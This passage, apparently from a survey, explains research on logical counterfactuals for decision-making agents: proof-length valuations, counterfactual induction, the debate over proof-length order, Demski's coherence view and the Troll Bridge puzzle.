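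One comment on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* raises the same problem by pointing out that mathematicians use theorems they have already proved as starting points. Adding Gödel's second theorem to the axioms makes it much easier to find the contradiction in the assumption that the agent gets 10. If this shortens the derivation of U = 0 from 20,000 symbols to 600 while that of U = 10 stays at 200, the valuation of U = 10 drops from 0.99 to 0.75. The revised conjecture specifies which new consistency axioms to add, but not which old theorems to leave out.

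### Counterfactual induction

*Counterfactual Induction* tries to combine these lengths with the market of logical induction. Let A now be a finite set of assumptions, possibly contradictory. The post's first idea is to value φ by

(length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A).

If refuting A takes a million symbols and refuting A with φ takes 10,000, then φ gets the value 0.01, the ratio of the two lengths. But if φ has nothing to do with the contradiction in A, neither φ nor not-φ shortens the refutation, and both get values of about 1. The post therefore uses a version of this ratio only as an upper limit and adds four requirements: the values of φ and not-φ must add up to 1, A itself must have the value 1, sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic given A must have equal values, and the value of "φ or ψ" must not exceed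 the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

Such values need not be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events must happen, every statement that names one, two or three of them as the candidates could have the value 1/2. Four of these statements name three events, and under any probability distribution their probabilities add up to 3. If the market used such probabilities as prices, a trader could sell one share of each of the four statements for a total of 3 and owe only 2, because each share pays out its statement's value of 1/2. To avoid this sure loss, the market has to quote prices that aren't probabilities either.

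The author showed that values meeting the other requirements exist, but not that they can also meet the one about "φ or ψ", and invited readers to suggest assumptions about how to count proof length under which they can. Even with such assumptions, many valuations would satisfy the requirements. The upper limit also depends on the proof system. If translation can lengthen proofs by a factor of up to 10 in each direction, the ratio can change by a factor of 100, so the limit of 0.01 could rise to 1 and exclude nothing.

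### Whose proof lengths?

Some participants in this work doubted that proof length was special. *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals* treats a proof of length k as an observation made at "logical time" k, so that influence runs only from easier facts to harder ones. In the discussion published with it, Daniel Satanove replied that other orderings would probably work as well, such as one that delays all proofs of simple sums by one step. He wanted the order to describe how a given agent learns theorems, not a property of mathematics. Eisenstat found it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. But he also saw problems with tying the order to an agent's knowledge, because agents sometimes have to ask what would follow if something they know were false.

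Demski later gave up the search for a correct procedure. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares the study of counterfactuals to probability theory, where researchers made progress by leaving the choice of prior open and asking only which beliefs are coherent. Similarly, a very broad range of counterfactuals may be acceptable, subject to a few constraints. One constraint is that a counterfactual about something that turns out to be true must agree with what actually happens. Demski also argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, so in real situations the two should agree.

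A puzzle called Troll Bridge shows why an agent's counterfactuals must not always agree with what it can prove. Crossing a bridge has a payoff of 10 and staying has a payoff of 0, but if the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. An agent that bases its counterfactuals on proofs can prove by Löb's theorem that crossing is bad, much as in the counterexample above, so it stays. Demski would keep the agent's counterfactual value for crossing at 10 even supposing that such a proof exists. The proof by Löb's theorem then fails, and the agent crosses. Demski doesn't work out a set of constraints that achieves this, but holds that a short proof that an action is bad doesn't settle what would happen if the agent took it.
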